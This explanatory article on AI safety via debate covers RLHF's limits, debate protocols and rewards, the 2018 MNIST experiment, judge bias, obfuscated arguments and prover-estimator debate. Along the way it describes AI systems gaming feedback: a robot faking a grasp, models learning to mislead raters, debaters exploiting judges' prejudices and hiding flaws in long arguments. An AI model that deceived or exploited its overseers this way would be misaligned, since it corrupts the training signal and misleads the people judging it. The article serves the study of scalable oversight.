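# Does AI Debate Amplify Human Rationality or Human Bias? Judges, Persuasion and the Training Signal

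## How a debate between AI systems becomes a training signal

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems debate a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training then changes the debaters so that they win more often. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of a family of methods, called scalable oversight, for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

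### The limits of human feedback

Debate is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. The rules of chess determine the reward for a game, and a short program can score a sum with a known answer. No comparable rules or program exist for scoring a summary of a legal file or a piece of medical advice.

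Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions as the training signal. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then trains to earn high predicted ratings. Because of the predictor, a person had to review only about 0.1% of the system's behaviour in the early version that DeepMind (2017) described. A cheaper variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human raters with an AI model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of these methods, RLAIF inherits many of the same concerns.

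OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) illustrates the main concern. It describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, but that kind of fix depends on somebody noticing the trick.

People notice less when the material is harder. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave paid raters 3,957 questions on the sort of work that oversight involves, such as spotting an unsafe plan or a deceptive model. Committees of three raters, deciding by plurality, were right 62.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the figure describes human judgement when oversight is difficult,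 not human judgement in general. Debate is meant to help in these difficult cases.

Whether RLHF makes matters worse is less settled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check a model's answers about a long story. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the code. The model that assigned rewards never received the story, and the model in training received a version so short that in about 86–88% of cases it did not contain enough to settle the answer. When they repaired another version of the experiment and ran it on a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no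 longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the tests with people. The size of the original effect therefore deserves little weight, though Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead the people who give it.

Irving and colleagues described three kinds of task, each harder for a person to supervise than the last. A person can demonstrate the first kind, and can recognise success in the second even without being able to perform it, as with a robot's backflip. In the third kind, the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Continuing this exchange for enough turns produces a debate.

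### The rules of the game

In the simplest version of the game:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggested "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." These rules don't require either debater to lie. The debaters choose their own answers and may give the same one, although experimenters often assign one of them a false answer to see whether it can win.

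A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. Human competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered, which rewards raising many arguments, but here the debate can stay on a single point. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues compared judging such a debate to scoring a game of Go. An amateur cannot assess a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and so learns something about who plays better. The comparison applies to arguments only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is the central claim of their proposal.

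Training then requires turning the verdict into a number. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a slightly different form of debate, in which a proposer solved a mathematics problem and a critic attacked the solution. A weaker model read both and voted eight times, independently, on whether the proposer should win. Before any penalties for length or format, the proposer's reward was *r*, its share of the votes, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If the proposer won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

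Such a game is constant-sum, because the two rewards always add up to one. Subtracting a half from each gives +0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero, as in the 2018 rules, and doesn't change what either side should do to win. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk on research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, described the same arrangement with a judge's confidence in place of votes. A judge who is 75% sure of answer A gives A's debater a small positive reward and B's debater a small negative one.

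The last step is to update the model that debates. In the DeepMind experiment, a single model played both proposer and critic under different instructions, and each round of training updated it on practice runs from both roles. This is self-play, the technique behind the Go and chess program AlphaZero. The opponent improves at about the same rate as the player, so the game does not become too easy. The judge was not updated at any point in training.

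The debates can stop after training. When a user asks a question, the model gives the answer it would have opened a debate with.

### One dispute, from first statement to reward

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language announcement of the proposal, works through a small example that people can play. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge does not see. The debaters may say anything and may draw rectangles, which appear to the judge on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph, and these pixels are the only information in the debate that is guaranteed to be true.

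Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice says it is a cat, and Bob says it is a dog. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that there is an eye there, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob must then explain why there is none, and his explanation commits him to another claim about the picture. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Bob has no plausible way to avoid the disagreement. Alice reveals the pixel, and the judge rules in her favour.

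If Alice and Bob were copies of a model in training, and the judge were certain that Alice had won, Alice's side would earn 1 and Bob's would earn 0. The training algorithm would then make moves like Alice's a little more likely in future debates and moves like Bob's a little less likely. One debate changes the model very little, but the changes add up over the many debates in a training run.

In informal games at OpenAI about the contents of a picture, the honest player tended to win. This is weak evidence about machines, because people are bad at inventing detailed lies quickly, and the players usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a chance. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, pointed out that a judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. A lying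 person would struggle to do this, but there is no reason to expect that a language model would.

### Who judges, and what researchers compare debate with

The judge in the original proposal is a person. Because people are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues expected that a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most debates in a real training run, and people would judge only some. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Its accuracy is also easy to measure by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

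Many experiments instead use a weaker AI model as the judge, without first training it on human verdicts. The DeepMind experiment does this, which makes its form of debate a variety of RLAIF. The choice is partly about cost, but Kenton and colleagues also consider it a natural way for AI development to proceed, with each generation of models judging the next. They concede that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, which would not be true of a person judging a system far more capable than any human. An AI judge can stand in for a person only insofar as the two make the same kinds of mistakes.

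To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called consultancy the stand-in for RLHF. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who ignored it and guessed would score 50%. In the version that Bowman described, the consultant gains only if the judge picks its side. The judge can question the consultant but has to find the flaws in its argument alone.

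Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that consultancy is artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would never have given. They preferred open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own answer. A protocol can look much better against a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time than against one that is usually right.

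### The 2018 image experiment

No AI system in 2018 could sustain an open-ended argument, so Irving and colleagues tested the game without words on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge at first saw none of it. Each debater named a digit, and then they took turns revealing single nonblank pixels until the judge had four or six. The pixels were always genuine, but a debater could choose them to mislead the judge.

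The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had already trained to recognise digits from a handful of randomly chosen pixels. It compared the two digits proposed by the debaters and chose the one it found more likely. Each debater was a search procedure rather than a trained network. Before every move it tried 10,000 continuations, using full access to the judge to calculate how it would respond. One debater always argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Irving and colleagues ran the game on each image once for each of the nine false digits, and counted the image as a win for honesty only if the true digit won every time.

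| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the lie | Debate, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the share of images on which the honest debater won, averaged over who moved first. Moving second helped the honest debater by about 3 percentage points when the liar had to name a digit at the start, and by 14 to 17 points when the liar did not. Making the liar name a digit at the start raised the honest debater's average by 25.5 points with four pixels and by 14.5 with six. Otherwise the liar can choose a digit to fit the pixels already revealed, which is a good reason for the rule that debaters state their answers before they argue.

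These numbers were encouraging, but they matter more to the history of the idea than as evidence about people, because the classifier had no human prejudices and the debaters could not use words to persuade it. With random pixels, its errors were scattered fairly evenly over the digits. In debate, the search found lies that worked on this judge, and they clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this pattern to the ban on revealing blank pixels, which kept an honest debater from showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

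A human judge's verdict can depend on loyalties and settled opinions as well as on the arguments, and the reward doesn't show which of these decided it. A debater can therefore be rewarded for a careful argument or for an appeal to the judge's prejudice. Because training reinforces whatever won, it could make debaters better at either.

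## What it means to amplify rationality or to amplify bias

Writers on debate use the word "amplify" for three effects. Debate can let a judge settle questions that would otherwise be too hard. It can raise the judge's accuracy. It can also raise the judge's sensitivity to some feature of the arguments, so that verdicts follow that feature more strongly as the debaters improve. Debate amplifies rationality if that feature is truth, and bias if it is flattery or an appeal to prejudice. Because these effects are separate, a judge can be right more often overall and yet become easier to fool on one subject.

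### Reach: the analogy from complexity theory

Irving and colleagues used an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to argue that debate lets a judge settle harder questions. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The class of problems H can settle then depends on how many statements it receives about a question *q*.

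| Statements heard | When the answer is yes | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts *q* | P | Learning from people's own answers |
| One | Some statement *x* makes H accept | NP | Reinforcement learning with one system |
| Two | Some *x* makes H accept whatever reply *y* follows | Σ₂P | A game of two rounds |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE | Debate |

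P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

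Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question it could not answer alone. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can test whether one number is prime, but cannot test a billion of them. So Alice must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of the counts is too, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about thirty splits a single number remains for the judge to test. If Alice's total is true, Bob has no winning challenge.

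The judge does not have to read the whole exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that gate, which takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of reading for a computation with *s* gates, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

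These results assume a great deal about the judge. In the 2018 theorem, a mathematician can choose a suitable H for each problem, but nobody can choose how human judgement works. H also performs the final check without error or bias. Irving and colleagues described the arguments as "analogies only".

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes between random and systematic mistakes by the judge. If the mistakes are random, asking the same question many times can average them out. If people reliably give the same wrong answer, asking again only confirms it, and the protocol has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Systematic mistakes can matter even if they are rare among the questions people normally face, because trained debaters might steer their debates towards the unusual questions that people get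 wrong.

Some questions also fit badly into a single line of argument. A doctor may weigh a dozen weak signs together, while a debate follows one dispute to its end. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. They expected this to work when the considerations simply add up, but not necessarily otherwise. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, debate still has no good way to combine correlated evidence, such as ten news reports that all rely on one witness.

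### Accuracy and sensitivity: a simple model

Accuracy is easier to measure if the experimenter knows the right answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. But an accuracy figure does not show what changed the judges' minds.

A simple model with invented numbers, meant only as an illustration, helps to separate the influences. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and positive log-odds favour the honest side. In the model,

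log-odds that the honest side wins = T − R.

T is the weight of truth, or how strongly evidence and logic move the judge towards the right answer. R is the weight of the opponent's unanswered rhetoric, meaning persuasion that is irrelevant to the answer and that the honest side neither matches nor exposes. The honest side's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−(T − R)).

| Debaters | T | R | Honest side wins |
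|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, no unanswered rhetoric | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| Weaker, unanswered rhetoric | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Stronger, no unanswered rhetoric | 1.2 | 0 | 77% |
| Stronger, unanswered rhetoric | 1.2 | 1.8 | 35% |

The same debate protocol, with the same judge, can amplify either rationality or bias. With the weaker debaters in the table, the honest side has a 60% chance of winning. That chance falls to 45% if only the dishonest side uses rhetoric, and returns to 60% if both sides use it equally well. The stronger debaters are three times as good at both presenting evidence and using rhetoric. Their skill raises the honest side's chance from 60% to 77% when neither side has a rhetorical advantage, but lowers it from 45% to 35% when the dishonest side has one.

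Even when the two sides' rhetoric cancels out, training gives both a reason to keep using it. If the honest side gives it up while its opponent keeps it, the honest side's chance of winning drops from 60% to 45%. A high score also doesn't prove that the judge is following the evidence. If only the honest side uses rhetoric, its log-odds of winning are 0.4 + 0.6 and it wins 73% of the time. The judge is right more often, but the winner learns to rely on rhetoric because it is rewarded for using it.

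Both debaters can exploit a judge's taste for confident prose, but only one can exploit a prejudice in favour of one answer. Suppose the judge must decide which of two people committed a theft, and distrusts one of them because of where that person comes from. Only the debater who accuses that person can appeal to the distrust. If the prejudice has a weight of 0.6, the honest side wins 45% of the time when the distrusted person is innocent and 73% when that person is guilty. If both situations are equally common, the average is 59%, almost the same as for a judge without the prejudice. Tripling the debaters' skill changes the two figures to 35% and 95%, for an average of 65%. Overall accuracy rises by six points, but innocent people whom the judge distrusts are worse off, which an experiment that reports only average accuracy would not show.

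The model is crude because it treats truth and rhetoric as separate quantities, although rhetoric can also distract a judge from the evidence, and a good reply can turn an opponent's rhetoric against them. Still, researchers have applied the same mathematical form to real verdicts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a log-odds model to people's judgements of detective stories and found that manipulative rhetoric on one side moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. In consultancy, there is no opponent to answer the rhetoric. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of scalable oversight, describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

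### How good a judge has to be

Whether truth outweighs rhetoric depends on the judge, so Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the success of debate is partly a question of human psychology. They described one judge who is biased but willing to adjust once somebody reveals the bias. An honest debater can win by revealing it, and the debates may end up unbiased. Another judge readily accepts misleading evidence for a favourite belief and ignores any explanation of what is wrong with it, so the best way to win is to supply more misleading evidence.

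They inferred from such cases that debate would improve the reasoning of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the weaknesses of judges below it. They gave no figure for the threshold and called the idea "only intuition".

The log-odds model behaves this way if better debaters multiply T and R by the same factor. Suppose truth has a weight of 0.4 for two judges, while unanswered rhetoric has a weight of 0.3 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The honest side wins 52% of debates before the first judge and 45% before the second. With debaters ten times as skilled, it wins 73% and 12%, so a modest difference between the judges leads to a large difference in what training rewards. Real debaters may not improve evenly at both skills, though. Irving and Askell also allowed that the threshold could vary widely from one question to another, so the same person might be a good enough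 judge of tax law but not of immigration.

Irving and colleagues had already worried about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one believes its conclusion. They expected skilled debaters to try to influence this bias in the judge, which they thought would help only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. Their possible remedies included majority votes and training for judges. Majority voting improves accuracy only if judges are right more than half the time, as Irving and Askell noted with reference to Condorcet's jury theorem. With 101 independent judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

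Experiments with AI judges offer some support for the idea of a threshold. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the verdicts for three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked much less once a critic joined in, treating the disagreement as evidence in itself. Whether a judge is good enough for debate to help may therefore depend partly on its habit of checking claims.

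*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI systems work through their disagreement together. The collaborative format did better by 6.3% on average with the weakest AI judge, while debate did better by 2.8% and 3.7% with stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of arguing models, so it is tentative evidence that collaboration works better with weak judges, and it doesn't establish how strong a judge must be before debate works better.

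### Experiments with people in every role

AI systems could not carry on such debates in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. Picking debaters at random would not answer this, because most people lie badly and would lose for that reason. The debaters would need practice, and the experimenters would have to select those who won most often.

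The task also needed a right answer that the experimenters knew and the judge did not, and a plausible false answer. The debaters had to know more than the judge, who still needed some facts to check. Tone of voice, eye contact or slow replies could not be allowed to give the liar away, so Irving and Askell suggested showing judges a finished transcript. Their most realistic design had two experts debate a question from their own field, with a layperson as judge.

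Researchers at OpenAI informally tested debates between an honest expert and a liar, judged by laypeople, on questions from theoretical computer science. In one debate, the judge misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest expert did not realise this and never corrected the mistake. In a later debate, about quantum computers, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest expert. Two informal debates cannot establish how accurate lay judges are, but the first shows that an honest debater can lose because the judge misunderstands the question.

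To study prejudice, Irving and Askell suggested building on an experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and randomly gave them white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The choice of name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell wanted to know how a few steps of debate would change this effect. Arguing against a candidate because of their name might look so racist that some judges would turn against the argument. But they also warned that AI systems might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it convinces people. The experiment can detect either result without establishing who deserves the job, because the name should make no difference.

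UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda takes up many of these proposals, such as giving judges time to confer and weighting their verdicts by confidence. It still lists as an open question whether small changes to a debate's input can produce drastically different results. Language models can now play the debaters, as they did for Liu and colleagues and for Carro and colleagues, so experimenters no longer depend on finding experts who can lie well, though they still need human judges.

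### When a feeling is an error and when it is a value

UK AISI's agenda assumes that every output has a quality that somebody could in principle know. This assumption is harder to defend for questions of value, so *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI. Separating them in a debate requires knowing whether a feeling that sways the judge is a mistake or part of what the judge cares about.

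We cannot tell which of people's choices are mistakes just by observing what they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a set of goals and a planning process that turns goals into actions and includes all of a person's biases. It proves that any goals are compatible with any behaviour if the planning process is free to vary. Someone who keeps losing at chess could be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because reversing both the goals and the planning gives an explanation of about the same complexity. Some assumption about what counts as a mistake has to come from outside the observations.

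Irving and Askell supply such an assumption by defining values as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection", with allowance for differences between groups. The corrected values are those people would reach if they had all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time, and understood their own biases. Philosophers call the result of such reflection reflective equilibrium.

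By this standard, a feeling is an error if its influence would disappear on reflection, and part of the judge's values if it would remain. Disgust at drinking purified waste water often depends on a belief that the water is still dirty. If a judge learns that it is clean and stops objecting, the disgust was an error. Disgust at someone mocking a corpse doesn't depend on such a belief, and most people would keep it. Fear misleads a judge when it makes a rare danger seem common, but a person who knows the odds may still make extra sacrifices to avoid one particular way of dying. Loyalty is harder to classify, and it matters in both of the following cases.

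In the first case, a judge choosing between job applicants prefers one from the judge's own community, out of loyalty to its members or fear of outsiders. The preference is a bias if the question is who would do the job better, because it has no bearing on the answer. But if the question is who ought to get the job, the judge might defend loyalty as a value. Many people would give up the preference on seeing that they had rated two identical résumés differently, but some would stand by their choice. For them, the definition would count the preference as a value, so a debate that made their verdicts follow it more closely would not be amplifying a bias.

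That is hard to accept. *Justice After Identity* (2026), an essay on language models and justice, argues that misinformation and oppressive conditions can shape preferences, so preferences are evidence about what an AI system should do but not the final standard. Irving and Askell deliberately set this issue aside. They wanted to train AI systems on what people consider good and took no position on whether anything is good in a more objective sense.

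The other case is the trust game, an experiment in which an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. A trustee who cares only about money would keep everything, so by that standard returning half out of loyalty is a mistake. Irving and Askell pointed out that in some communities returning at least half is the correct action. Researchers could discover this by asking previous players how much a trustee should return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. Loyalty is relevant to what trustees should do, but a judge who lets it inflate an estimate of what most trustees do has made a factual error. A debater could exploit this confusion by switching from one question to the other.

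### When people reflect and still disagree

People with the same facts and plenty of time may still reach different conclusions, for example about whether duties to family outweigh duties to strangers. This is a serious objection to using reflection as the standard, and Irving and Askell accepted that such disagreements would persist. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that AI alignment is usually described as making systems act on human intentions or values, which leaves open which values and whose. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, add that some of the agreement on "human preferences" as the target is only in words, because the phrase is so flexible.

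Irving and Askell replied that an AI system does not have to resolve every disagreement. It can choose an action that is reasonable on all the competing views, or leave the matter to further human discussion, and in most cases it can safely do nothing. They conceded that a driver whose brakes have failed cannot wait. Even in slower decisions, doing nothing is not always neutral, since an applicant who gets no reply has effectively been turned down.

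Reflection has another weakness as a standard for debate, because the debaters choose what the judge reflects on. Irving and Askell hoped that debate would approximate reflective equilibrium, but two skilled debaters might lead the same person to opposite conclusions by raising different considerations first. The judge's final opinion is therefore not proof that the reflection was fair.

Experimenters can test part of this without knowing the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a ground truth. Accuracy has no meaning there, but an experimenter can still swap the names on two résumés, or reverse the order of the arguments, and see whether the verdict changes. This would expose influences that nearly everyone thinks should not affect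 a verdict. It would not show which of two judges is right when both have reflected carefully and disagree about loyalty. If judges' verdicts supply the training reward, the debaters will learn to appeal to whichever view is more common among the judges.

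## Whether a false claim is harder to defend than to refute

Debate rewards honesty only if honest debaters tend to win. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they accepted that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. One common-sense argument for the claim, and the starting point of *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025), is that the side that is right generally has more and better arguments to choose from. Another is that a lie has to fit the surrounding facts, as does each new lie told to protect it.

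Having better material does not guarantee a win, however. For a lie to lose, five things have to be true:

1. The false claim has a flaw that a debater can show in a few statements.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The judge recognises the flaw on seeing it.
4. The liar has no reply that works on the judge as well as the exposure did.
5. Training leads the debaters to play this way.

The lie goes unexposed if any one condition fails. If each of the first four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the honest side would expose the lie in only about 66% of debates.

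### Flaws that nobody can find

An argument is usually long because it has many branches, and a debate has to follow only one of them. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other, Bob, replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They keep narrowing the dispute until the judge has only one inference to check. Because Alice named the *first* mistake, she has accepted everything before it and cannot keep moving her objection from step to step.

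This works if Alice knows where the mistake is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics problems with people as debaters and judges, and found that a debater in Alice's position often did not know. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

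Their simplest illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two different primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. In the example, Alice claims that the number is prime. If it were not, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the range up to the square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor.

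Exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false. Bob has run the test, so he knows that there is a false claim, but he can only guess which one it is unless he factors the number. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to an interval where Alice is telling the truth. If he guesses right, she divides that interval into ten more, which she can do without knowing where the factor is. If the factor is equally likely to be in any interval, Bob's chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is one in a million.

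Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that testing a number is easy and factoring it is hard, so his failure to find the false claim proves nothing. They were more worried about the physics problems, where they found nothing similar that would expose the dishonest argument. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends both points in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, each repetition doubles the number of steps but leaves exactly one false. After ten repetitions there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it sound.

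A rule against long, intricate arguments would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can also be long and intricate. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each had around thirty steps with less than half of the argument finished. The honest and dishonest answers to the final questions were also close. The widest gap was about 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one debater say it is sound and the other say it must contain a mistake somewhere.

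Tests of language models also suggest that recognizing that a solution is flawed and identifying the flaw are separate skills. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave models worked solutions in which experts had marked the errors. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at saying what the flaw was. The hardest task used arguments about computer code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40.1% of them, and the human baseline was 26.4%. Some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among the experts about what counted as the fault. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger. But in a debate between stronger models, the dishonest side is also more capable and can hide its mistake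 among harder steps.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols of this kind in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. But for a large change to a computer program, the debaters would have to explain why every piece of the code works. Many conclusions that an expert reaches quickly would take far too long to justify to a layperson this way.

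Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol that keeps debates short and does not ask the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
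2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
5. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the question. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses by the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, Bob gains and Alice loses.
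6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2. In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice says that a program works and Bob puts the chance at 60%. Alice says this is too low and offers several tests as evidence. Bob's probabilities for the tests imply an 80% chance that the program works. He has contradicted himself by 20 percentage points in the direction Alice predicted, so she gains 0.2 times the weight of that round. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover who loses points early can more than recover them when Bob's estimates eventually conflict with the truth.

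In the factoring example, Bob assigns zero probability to the number being prime. He gives each of the ten intervals a 90% chance of containing no factor, and adds that exactly one must contain a factor. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. She can continue with any interval, but she doesn't know where the factor is, so she cannot predict the direction of Bob's error well enough to gain from it on average. She also misses the small reward she would have earned at the start by admitting that the number is not prime.

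Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a suitable argument can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator, however powerful. They also proved that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can limit the prover's average reward, and this limit falls as the prover answers fewer questions correctly. If training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. These guarantees concern averages over many questions, so the payoff in a single debate can still favour the wrong side.

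A suitable argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors about its parts must not have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most studies do. It takes ten overturned results to remove the majority. If those ten are picked at random, each of the 40 results has a one-in-four chance of being overturned and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead has ten steps that must all be true, one wrong step is enough to change the conclusion. If that step is picked at random, each step has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10.

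The difference affects how long training takes, because the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 64 when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10.

If the only arguments a prover can find for a true answer are unstable, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since it rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. They suggest that machine-checkable proofs could settle the mathematical parts of a question and leave the less exact parts to debate. That is sensible, but Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell an honest, delicate argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol rejects both. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions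 don't have them.

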